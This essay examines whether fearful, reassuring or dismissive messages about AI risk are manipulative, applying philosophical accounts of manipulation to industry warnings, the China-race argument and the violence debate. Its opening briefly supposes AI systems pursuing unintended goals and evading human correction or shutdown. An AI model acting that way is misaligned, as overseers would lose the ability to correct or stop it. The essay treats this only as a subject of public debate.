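# Are Reassuring and Dismissive Messages About AI Risk Manipulative?

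## What manipulation is and how to test a message for it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or a major war, up to human extinction. Someone might use an AI system as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen or bring down a power grid. An AI system might also pursue goals that its makers did not intend, and people might no longer be able to correct it or switch it off.

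Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on the neural networks that led to today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun thinks such fears are badly overblown. Published estimates of the probability range from well under one per cent to more than half, and there are no past cases to check them against.

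Much of what the public hears about AI risk therefore comes from people trying to move opinion one way or the other. Critics often accuse those who warn of catastrophe of manipulating the public through fear. Messages that lower concern can be reassuring, presenting the risk as small or under control, or dismissive, discrediting the worry or the people who hold it. Whether these can be manipulative too depends on what manipulation is. Roughly, it is influence that works by misleading, pressuring or bypassing a person's judgment instead of informing it, but philosophers differ on the exact test.

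The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) begins with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of arguments. It lists ten tactics he could still use, including nagging her, making her feel guilty, threatening to sulk, heightening a fear she has about her plan, and playing down the drawbacks of the plan he prefers. So the everyday idea of manipulation covers soothing people as well as scaring them.

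### Lies, mistakes, spin and persuasion

Lying is one of several concepts closely related to manipulation. In *Manipulative Actions*, the philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) defined lying as asserting something the speaker does not believe in order to get someone else to believe it. A lie can therefore turn out to be true, and someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. This matters in arguments about AI, where a confident forecast, whether reassuring or alarming, may prove badly wrong even though nobody lied.

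Spin is harder to classify. Manson (2012), in *Making Sense of Spin*, describes it as a form of selective claim-making, in which the speaker chooses which aspects of a situation to mention, and in which words, to promote something. Manson holds that spin need not deceive anyone. But selection can still mislead. Noggle gives the example of a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning that a very high share of the money goes to overhead, including large salaries for its managers. Even if every word of the appeal is true, he counts it as manipulation because the charity deliberately leaves out something donors need to know.

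Some speakers have no interest in the truth at all. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls what they say bullshit, and in *On Bullshit* he identifies its essence as "indifference to how things really are". A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't, so what he says may happen to be true, as a review in Philosophy Now points out.

Ordinary persuasion offers people reasons they can evaluate. Coercion narrows their options until only one makes sense. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, observe that both are open, because people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them.

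### Five accounts of manipulation

Noggle argues that manipulating someone means trying to lead them astray, by moving their beliefs, desires or emotions away from an ideal condition. Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should agree with the person's own view of what she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Suppose Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter could reasonably feel some regret, but Paul dislikes Mary and provokes Peter into being angry with her, which he can do without lying.

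The relevant ideal is the one the influencer himself accepts. Noggle rejected both an objective standard and the standard of the person being influenced, partly because people could then manipulate without knowing it, and a rule against doing something makes little sense if people can't tell when they are doing it. On this view, the method of influence doesn't determine whether it is manipulative. A speaker who describes starving children in vivid detail because he thinks his listener ought to feel sadder about them isn't manipulating, even though he is using something other than argument.

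Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how a person makes decisions, without the person noticing or being easily able to notice. They consider a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified, whereas a nutrition label is neither hidden nor exploitative. But much manipulation happens in plain sight. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses the philosopher Anne Barnhill's case of a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She sees what he is doing, but cancels the trip out of guilt. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to stay hidden, a sneaky car salesman would stop being a manipulator as soon as a customer saw through him, even though the salesman had done nothing different.

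An older idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The standard example is a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without having considered it. (Such advertising almost certainly works less well than its reputation suggests.) Taken literally, this definition covers hardly anything in ordinary life, since Tonya keeps thinking while Irving nags her. But if philosophers broaden it to include every influence other than argument, then wearing a good suit to a job interview counts as manipulation.

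Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, raised the different objection that a manipulator can work entirely with good reasons. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. He spends that time earning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Your reason was fully engaged throughout and served you well. Gorin thinks you were manipulated anyway, and most readers will probably agree. He says the same of a candidate who cares only about global warming, argues persuasively for whatever other policies the polls favour, and wins. Voters may have had excellent reasons to support those policies, but she would have argued for different ones had they polled better.

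Klenk builds his own account on this kind of case. On his definition, a person acts manipulatively when he aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregards whether that method will reveal to her any reasons she has for doing so. A parent who gets a small child into a coat by whatever trick works is manipulative in this sense. Klenk accepts that result because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. He first called the disregard "carelessness", but Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, changed the word to "indifference" because many manipulators choose their methods with great care. The later version also does not require a scheming individual, so a video site's recommendation system that shows people whatever keeps them watching can be manipulative even if no one at the company meant to mislead anyone.

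Pressure accounts of manipulation start from nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 work on informed consent in medicine. A doctor lets a patient see that he will be upset if she does not take a drug. She isn't convinced that she needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with him. He has neither deceived nor forced her. Defenders of this view hold that pressure short of coercion is enough for manipulation, but few think that all manipulation is pressure. In work from 2025, Noggle tries to unite pressure and trickery by arguing that both induce mistakes, and that the mistake under pressure is acting against one's own better judgment.

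### The sincere optimist

Which of these accounts we accept can determine whether a real message counts as manipulative. Suppose a man honestly believes that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely and that the public is far more frightened than it should be. He pays for a short film of a smiling child playing with a robot. The film contains no argument, and he chose it because it calmed test audiences better than anything else he tried.

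Under Noggle's test, this man is not manipulating viewers, because he wants them to feel what he thinks the facts warrant. The lack of argument doesn't count against him. Noggle considered the same kind of objection, about a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational methods, and accepted that the advertiser does not manipulate. Under Klenk's test, the optimist very likely is manipulating viewers, because he picked the film for its effect and would have picked it whether or not it gave them any reason to be calm. Under the hidden-influence account, the answer depends on whether viewers can see how the film is influencing them. A pressure account doesn't apply, because he hasn't pressured anyone.

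A sincere pessimist who commissions a frightening film gets the same verdicts. Noggle's account can clear someone of manipulation without clearing them of other wrongs. He grants that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, but adds that the sincere racist may be worse than someone who only pretends to be racist.

Some philosophers have concluded that we shouldn't look for a single definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen argues that there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and innocent influence. Barnhill proposes the more practical approach of identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation, then asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. This approach suits public arguments about AI because people who accept different definitions still have to judge the same advertisement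 or speech.

### Five questions

The accounts yield five questions that anyone can put to a message.

1. Does the evidence support the claim?
2. Does the audience know who is behind the message?
3. Does the emotion fit the evidence?
4. Do the real options stay in view?
5. Does the speaker care whether the claim is true?

The question about evidence comes from the idea of manipulation as trickery. Noggle's version of that idea looks at what the speaker believes. The question instead uses the standard of Jason Hanna and others, who look at whether the belief the speaker plants is in fact faulty, because an outsider can check evidence far more easily than a speaker's mind. But a weakly supported claim may be an honest mistake, so a bad answer shows that the message is wrong but doesn't show whether the speaker is a manipulator.

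The question about who is behind the message is based on the hidden-influence account. Susser and colleagues argue that people who know someone is trying to influence them can take that into account when they decide. For example, readers need to know that a tobacco company paid for an article on smoking before they can discount it for that reason. A message can still be manipulative when its source is disclosed, as the example of the father with the daughter bound for New York shows.

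Noggle is concerned with whether emotion matches the evidence, and Gorin gives a political example. Officials who want a law that will strengthen their hold on power spread alarm through friendly media, then present the law as a security measure. Frightened citizens give too much weight to anything that promises safety. Officials who wanted to stop a law could spread calm in the same way. Imagining the same technique used for the opposite conclusion is a useful check on one's own bias.

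Much of the support for the question about options comes from accounts that treat manipulation as pressure. The patient could still refuse the drug, but refusing now looks harder than it is. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, says that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves them alone and perverts the way she chooses. A speaker who presents one course as the only one available perverts the way the listener chooses without making any threat. Noggle's demand for relevance also supports the question, because someone making a decision needs to have the alternatives in mind.

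The question about the speaker's concern for truth comes from Frankfurt and Klenk, whose accounts are similar. Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether his claim is true, while Klenk's manipulator may be quite sure that he is right but does not care whether his method lets the audience see why they should accept the claim. As a starting point for spotting manipulation, Klenk suggests comparing the message with the one the speaker would have chosen if he had wanted to show people their reasons for accepting the claim.

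The test has no separate question about whether a message bypasses reason, because every question involves that idea. Gorin's objection to the idea explains why it is necessary to ask whether the speaker cares about the truth, even when everything else looks fine. A true, well-supported and openly signed message can still be part of a manipulation. The answers don't add up to a score, because one very bad answer may matter more than three doubtful ones.

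### How calm misleads

Discussions of manipulation tend to treat fear as suspect and mostly overlook calm. Noggle borrows the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions steer attention, as when fear makes a person focus on a tornado. An emotion limits the information she takes into account, the inferences she draws and the options she seriously considers.

Reassurance can lead people to stop looking into a question that fear might have prompted them to investigate. Someone with a groundless fear has a motive to find out more and may discover that the fear is groundless. Someone who is calm without good reason has no such motive, so the mistake tends to persist. Groundless fear can also persist when frightened people listen only to those who confirm the danger. This argument rests on how emotions work, and it doesn't show that misplaced calm is more common or more harmful than misplaced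 fear.

A calming message can also be manipulative without containing anything false. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die. Gorin imagines a doctor who has already decided not to treat a ninety-year-old and quotes the death rate so that she will refuse the treatment. A surgeon eager to operate could instead reassure a patient by quoting the survival rate.

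### An airline announcement

An invented case shows how to use the five questions. A flight is an hour late, and the gate agent announces that technicians have found a small fault that is nothing to worry about. One of two identical sensors has failed, the rules allow the aircraft to fly on the other, and an engineer has signed it off. The agent does not mention that the airline will move anyone who asks to a later flight for free. She is reading from a script that uses the same words for every technical delay, whatever the fault.

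The evidence supports her claim. Passengers know that an airline employee is speaking, and can guess that the airline wants to fly a full plane. Calm is about the right response to the loss of a spare sensor. The announcement does well on these points but worse on options, because it leaves out the later flight, which a nervous flyer would have liked to hear about.

The problem with the script is that passengers would have heard the same sentence if the fault had been serious, so it gives them no evidence about their aircraft. They are right to be calm, but nothing they have heard gives them a reason to be. On Noggle's account, the agent has manipulated nobody, because she believes what she reads out. The manager who wrote the script is harder to defend, because he arranged for passengers to feel calm even on days when he would think they shouldn't. On Klenk's account, he is manipulative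 every day, even when the plane is fine.

The airline can argue that gate agents are not engineers, that a fixed phrase stops them from guessing, and that panic helps no one. This defence is much stronger in the air, where passengers cannot get off and calm people follow instructions better. Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong unless something weightier overrides the objection, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where the bomb is. Even then it would be better to avoid manipulation if possible, and at the gate it is possible. The agent could say that one of two sensors has failed, that the other does the same job, that an engineer has approved the flight, and that anyone who prefers to wait can change flights at the desk.

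Anyone who had the script could quickly tell whether the airline cared about the truth. Politicians, companies and campaigners seldom leave such evidence. As Noggle points out, to know whether Smith is manipulating Jones into anger, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. We can seldom know this about a stranger. With public speakers, the evidence has to come from their conduct: whether they correct their errors, whether they say the same thing in private, and whether their message changes when the facts do.

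## The charge that warnings about AI manipulate through fear

Critics have long asked similar questions of people who warn of AI catastrophe. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* dismissed talk of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) as "fearmongering narratives". The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks for this reason. But this reasoning justifies investigating unlikely dangers, not overstating them, and overstatement is much of what the critics allege.

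### Who makes the charge

An early target of this charge was *The AI Dilemma*, a video talk by the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin that Harris began to share in April 2023. Harris and Raskin called the new systems "Gollem-class AIs", after the creature of Jewish folklore, and said that half of more than 700 leading researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Harris promoted the talk with a picture of a crashed aeroplane. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticised it in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She found that only 162 of the survey's 738 respondents had answered the question about losing control of AI, and that 81 of them had put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The question also covered "permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent could say 10 per cent without predicting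 that everyone would die.

In June 2026 the Georgetown computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, named this kind of warning from AI companies "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report which says that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport was referring to a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had already used a similar image. In a passage that Simon Willison reproduced in April 2025, Clark imagines Ford saying that its cars might decide to run over crowds, and calling this a long-term research challenge.

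Newport argues that if the companies believe their products could wreck the economy or end the species, they should stop and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe it, they are profiting from the anxiety of millions. Only the second possibility would be manipulation, because a company that believes its warning and keeps building may be reckless but has told people what it thinks. Newport himself doubts the second. In a television interview, PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he listed motives such as a higher valuation and easier recruiting, but he said the main explanation was probably that people in Silicon Valley simply talk this way, and he did not think it was a grand strategy.

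The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* relies mainly on financial evidence. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay on the dangers of AI, and 17 days later the company raised $30 billion. The article calls the essay both a warning and a pitch deck, because describing AI as "the most consequential technology in history" frightens the public and attracts investors.

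*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer unwelcome science by asking for more research. Other industries copied them, and even the nuclear industry, Kayser-Bril notes, always played its risks down. He argues that AI companies do the reverse, flooding the debate with future dangers so that present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small.

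Critics on the right focus on regulation. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that in October 2025 David Sacks, the venture capitalist then serving as the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals.

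Sacks was responding to Clark (2025), whose *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* describes a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and turns on the light to find a pile of clothes. With AI, Clark says, the light reveals real creatures, and some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public otherwise. He says he is "deeply afraid" and asks the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving systems.

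Clark replied mildly to Sacks, calling the attack "perplexing" and saying that Anthropic put its views in a "fact-forward way", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California law that requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Clark compared such rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said that thresholds could protect startups. Rules that spare small firms would be a poor way to shut them out, so the capture theory depends on the rules' contents, which anyone can check.

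The speech is more open to criticism than the law. Clark says he is sure the thing in the dark "is coming to life". His evidence is a set of tests in which Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of knowing that it was an AI tool. Yet in a preamble he says his argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are self-aware. He also tells listeners that they are guaranteed to lose if they believe the creature isn't real, which makes doubt look like a mistake. He could argue for publishing more data without making either claim.

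### Five complaints

After two attacks in the spring of 2026, OpenAI executives and an extremism researcher also complained that apocalyptic language can encourage violence. Each of the five complaints fits one of the five questions.

| Complaint | What the critics allege | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | The warning goes further than the evidence | Does the evidence support the claim? |
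| Self-interest | The speaker warns because fear pays, whatever the facts | Does the speaker care whether the claim is true? |
| Emotion in place of evidence | Monsters and crashed aeroplanes stand in for argument | Does the emotion fit the evidence? |
| Distraction | Talk of future catastrophe hides harms that governments could tackle now | Do the real options stay in view? |
| Incitement | Frightened people conclude that only drastic action is left | Do the real options stay in view? |

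Incitement fits the charge of manipulation least well, because an honest and accurate warning can still set off a violent person. Critics rarely ask who is behind these warnings, since most carry a famous name. Weiss-Blatt comes closest when she points out that groups worried about extinction paid for the survey.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Two articles published in autumn 2026 argued that warnings about AI are a form of marketing. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who predict extinction are really saying that their work matters enormously and deserves unprecedented investment. Weeks later, Serazio (2026) made a similar case to the business readers of Fortune in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

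Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all such stories "clearly false". He points out that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024, mostly academics, and over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. This also supports part of Harris's claim, though he had no such evidence when he made it. Alexander adds that the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was formally founded at the end of that year.

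Resignations are also hard for the theory to explain. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Staff quitting in alarm is not a usual way for a company to advertise. But knowing that a warning is sincere answers only one of the five questions. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) complains that Coxon gave little detail and no evidence about how the disaster would happen, and that journalists seldom asked.

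Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that companies invented the danger to sell products. It counts much less against the claim that people who believe in the danger also find it useful, and choose their words and timing accordingly. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* cites studies going back to the 1940s in which speakers became more persuasive by admitting weaknesses in their case. On Klenk's account, a sincere warning chosen for its persuasive effect could still be manipulative.

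The timing is weak evidence, however. By May 2026 Anthropic was reportedly seeking tens of billions more, so almost anything Amodei published would have fallen near a funding round. His best-known essay before that, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), was about how good the future could be.

Anthropic's warning about its model Mythos is harder to assess. The company judged the model too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding software flaws. Newport says the model was no great leap, and that the company alarmed the White House and then released it about six weeks later with some guardrails. Altman mocked the original restriction as "fear-based marketing". Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* reports that OpenAI restricted its own security tool not long afterwards. Both companies may have been responding to a danger or seeking an advantage.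 Outside tests of what the model can do, with and without the guardrails, would be better evidence for judging the warning than either company's motives.

### Does the industry mostly frighten people?

Kayser-Bril's contrast with tobacco works only if AI companies mostly warn about AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that AI could lead to human extinction. The heads of much larger companies in the industry have mostly said the opposite or said nothing.

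Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips behind the AI boom, told the New Yorker that AI works no differently from a microwave. As of December 2024, Elon Musk was the only serving head of a technology giant to have said outright that AI could threaten humanity's existence, although Microsoft's chief technology officer had signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023.

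Some people who had raised the alarm had also calmed down. By November 2023 Altman was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI didn't mention extinction.

These quotations come from famous people and are not a random sample. They also stop before 2026, when, as Alexander says, the warnings grew more dire and Anthropic and OpenAI began to suggest slowing down. Even so, they show that a few developers used the strategy Kayser-Bril describes at certain times, not that the whole industry did. His own article includes a counterexample, in which experts for Meta and YouTube, defending the companies in court against claims that they had designed addictive products, argued that the evidence was too weak, just as tobacco companies used to.

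### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group each read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

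Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their worry about present harms. They rated AI as more capable of causing those too, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In the third study, people in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

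One result did fit the claim that warnings distract from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the third study, which Hoes and Gilardi designed partly to replicate the first two, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

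This is good evidence about how a handful of headlines affects a reader in one sitting. It can't show the effect of years of coverage, or the effect on politicians, the people Kayser-Bril has most in mind. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised the industry's voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. That sequence fits his theory, but ordinary lobbying against the Act could also explain it. Price asks why governments shouldn't deal with both kinds of risk, though he concedes that time and money are limited.

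### The argument from violence

On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home. He had a manifesto that warned of human extinction by AI and threatened murder, according to Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*. Shortly before, someone had fired 13 shots into the house of an Indiana councilman who supported a data centre.

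Altman responded that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", though he also called people's fear of AI "justified", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told an interviewer that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that the industry should explain why AI would be good for people and their families. Lehane has an obvious interest in the public being optimistic about AI, but that doesn't make him wrong about the danger of violence.

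The extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams makes the fuller argument in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). She argues that people who think the end is near accept greater risks and become more willing to support extreme acts, a pattern she also finds in Islamic State and among white supremacists. Before the attack, the suspect told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams accepts that companies must be open about risks, but she wants them to speak from "facts and not fear".

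The suspect's statements make it plausible that fear of extinction motivated him, but one case is weak evidence of how such warnings affect the millions who hear them. The Indiana gunman left a note objecting to data centres. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, condemned all such violence in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He added that threats against public figures had risen across American politics, which AI can't explain, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus had reported an investor calling for violence against him.

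Abrams's advice is also hard to follow if the facts are frightening. A doctor can deliver bad news gently, but she can't make it good. A speaker can still tell listeners what they can lawfully do. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, says that the suspect posted 34 messages on its public forum and had no other role in the group. He wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026). PauseAI argues that petitions and peaceful protest make attacks less likely, because without them frightened people end up acting alone.

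## The argument that regulation lets China win

David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, warned the following June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China in AI and that overregulation could cost it the lead, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. His warning was itself a fear appeal, a message that tries to move people by arousing fear of a harm, in this case a Chinese victory. A listener can accept it without coming to think AI is any safer, because fear of China outweighs fear of AI.

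### From Facebook to the state AI laws

The idea of an AI race took hold in Washington in 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies used the idea. The article draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. The article collects testimony, advertisements and lobbying documents, then compares the companies' picture of China with Chinese policy papers and the views of China specialists. This evidence shows what companies said and wanted at the time, but it can't show how often they made other arguments instead or how many votes the China argument changed.

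According to the New Yorker, Altman appealed privately to competition with China as early as 2017, when he warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of public dollars so that OpenAI could keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches capable people at most mental work. One official later concluded that Altman's claim about the Chinese project "was just being used as a sales pitch".

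Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made this argument when he testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He said that American companies had to be able to innovate in areas such as facial recognition, or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, quotes his notes, which a photographer captured. His prepared answer to questions about breaking up Facebook was that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies".

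Others soon made the same argument. In 2021 twelve former security officials signed a letter warning that antitrust bills would hurt the US in its technology race with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. The next year a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against a federal privacy bill.

The argument was several years old when lawmakers turned to AI safety. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has written that the greatest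 risk of AI is that China wins global dominance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them.

OpenAI's 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright limits on training data. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead. Democrats talked about beating China too. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against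 China", and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

The fight then moved to whether federal law should override, or preempt, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026 the Republican congressman Brian Babin argued in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that winning the race depended on smart policy, not government control.

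By then Congress was moving the other way. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced that month, would have barred states from placing certain new duties on AI developers. In November one of the sponsors released a revised outline that would leave stricter state laws in place. Days later a council of governors from both parties reversed the race argument, writing that the US would not win if the public had no faith in the technology's safety, as Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reports. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, the industry's speaker, Matt Schruers, argued mainly that differing state rules are costly and confusing, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Schruers runs the lobby group CCIA, which published a paper in 2021 on the dangers of antitrust law to national security.

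### What the argument assumes

Losing six months in an ordinary commercial rivalry would be unfortunate, but it would not justify giving up on safety rules. The strong version of the China argument, in which losing would be a disaster, depends on five claims.

1. The US and China are racing to build the most powerful AI.
2. The race has a finish line.
3. Whoever crosses it first keeps a lasting advantage.
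4. The rule under discussion would slow the US enough to lose.
5. Nothing else would protect the American lead.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that the first three underlie Washington's whole AI strategy. He accepts that the competition and the risks are real, but thinks a strategy based on an incomplete understanding could be far worse than the threat. Opponents of regulation add the other two, often without stating them.

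### Why officials and analysts believe it

Belief in the race extends beyond companies with something to sell. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a January 2025 Axios report on background conversations with Joe Biden's senior officials. The officials did worry about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but in private they were "unusually blunt" that every move aimed to keep China from getting there first. Biden had imposed requirements on AI developers by executive order, so his officials were not looking for an excuse to leave the companies alone. The fact that they put China first even in private is good evidence that they meant it.

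Analysts who agree with them point to what AI could do for armies and economies. Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, expects AI to transform every industry and every battlefield, and thinks whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the 21st century. In the same article, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, says that China's best models used to be about seven months behind, and that Chinese developers copy American advances through "distillation", in which they open accounts on leading models and use the answers to train their own. In *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), JPMorganChase's analysts describe the competition as a test of each country's system of government and economy, and expect the stakes to rise.

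Some people want the US to race because they take AI catastrophe seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make AI safe, then build an international safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could make a totalitarian government permanent.

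A California law does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou. If an unsafe system built anywhere endangers everyone, slowing the more careful side could therefore make matters worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but accept that governments find it hard to stop a race to the bottom outside their own borders.

### Is China racing?

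China is competing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. The Bank of China has announced a one-trillion-yuan investment, and Reuters has reported that Beijing told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers.

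It is much less clear whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI before Washington. Transformer's article points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI blueprint, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's current five-year plan, published in March 2026, commits only cautiously to "explore development paths" for general AI. The country's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries used at once without any one of them winning. The government has also not pooled the country's computing power in one programme, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. CERRE (2026), a European think tank on regulation, likewise finds that Chinese policy is broadening from developing AI to also spreading its use.

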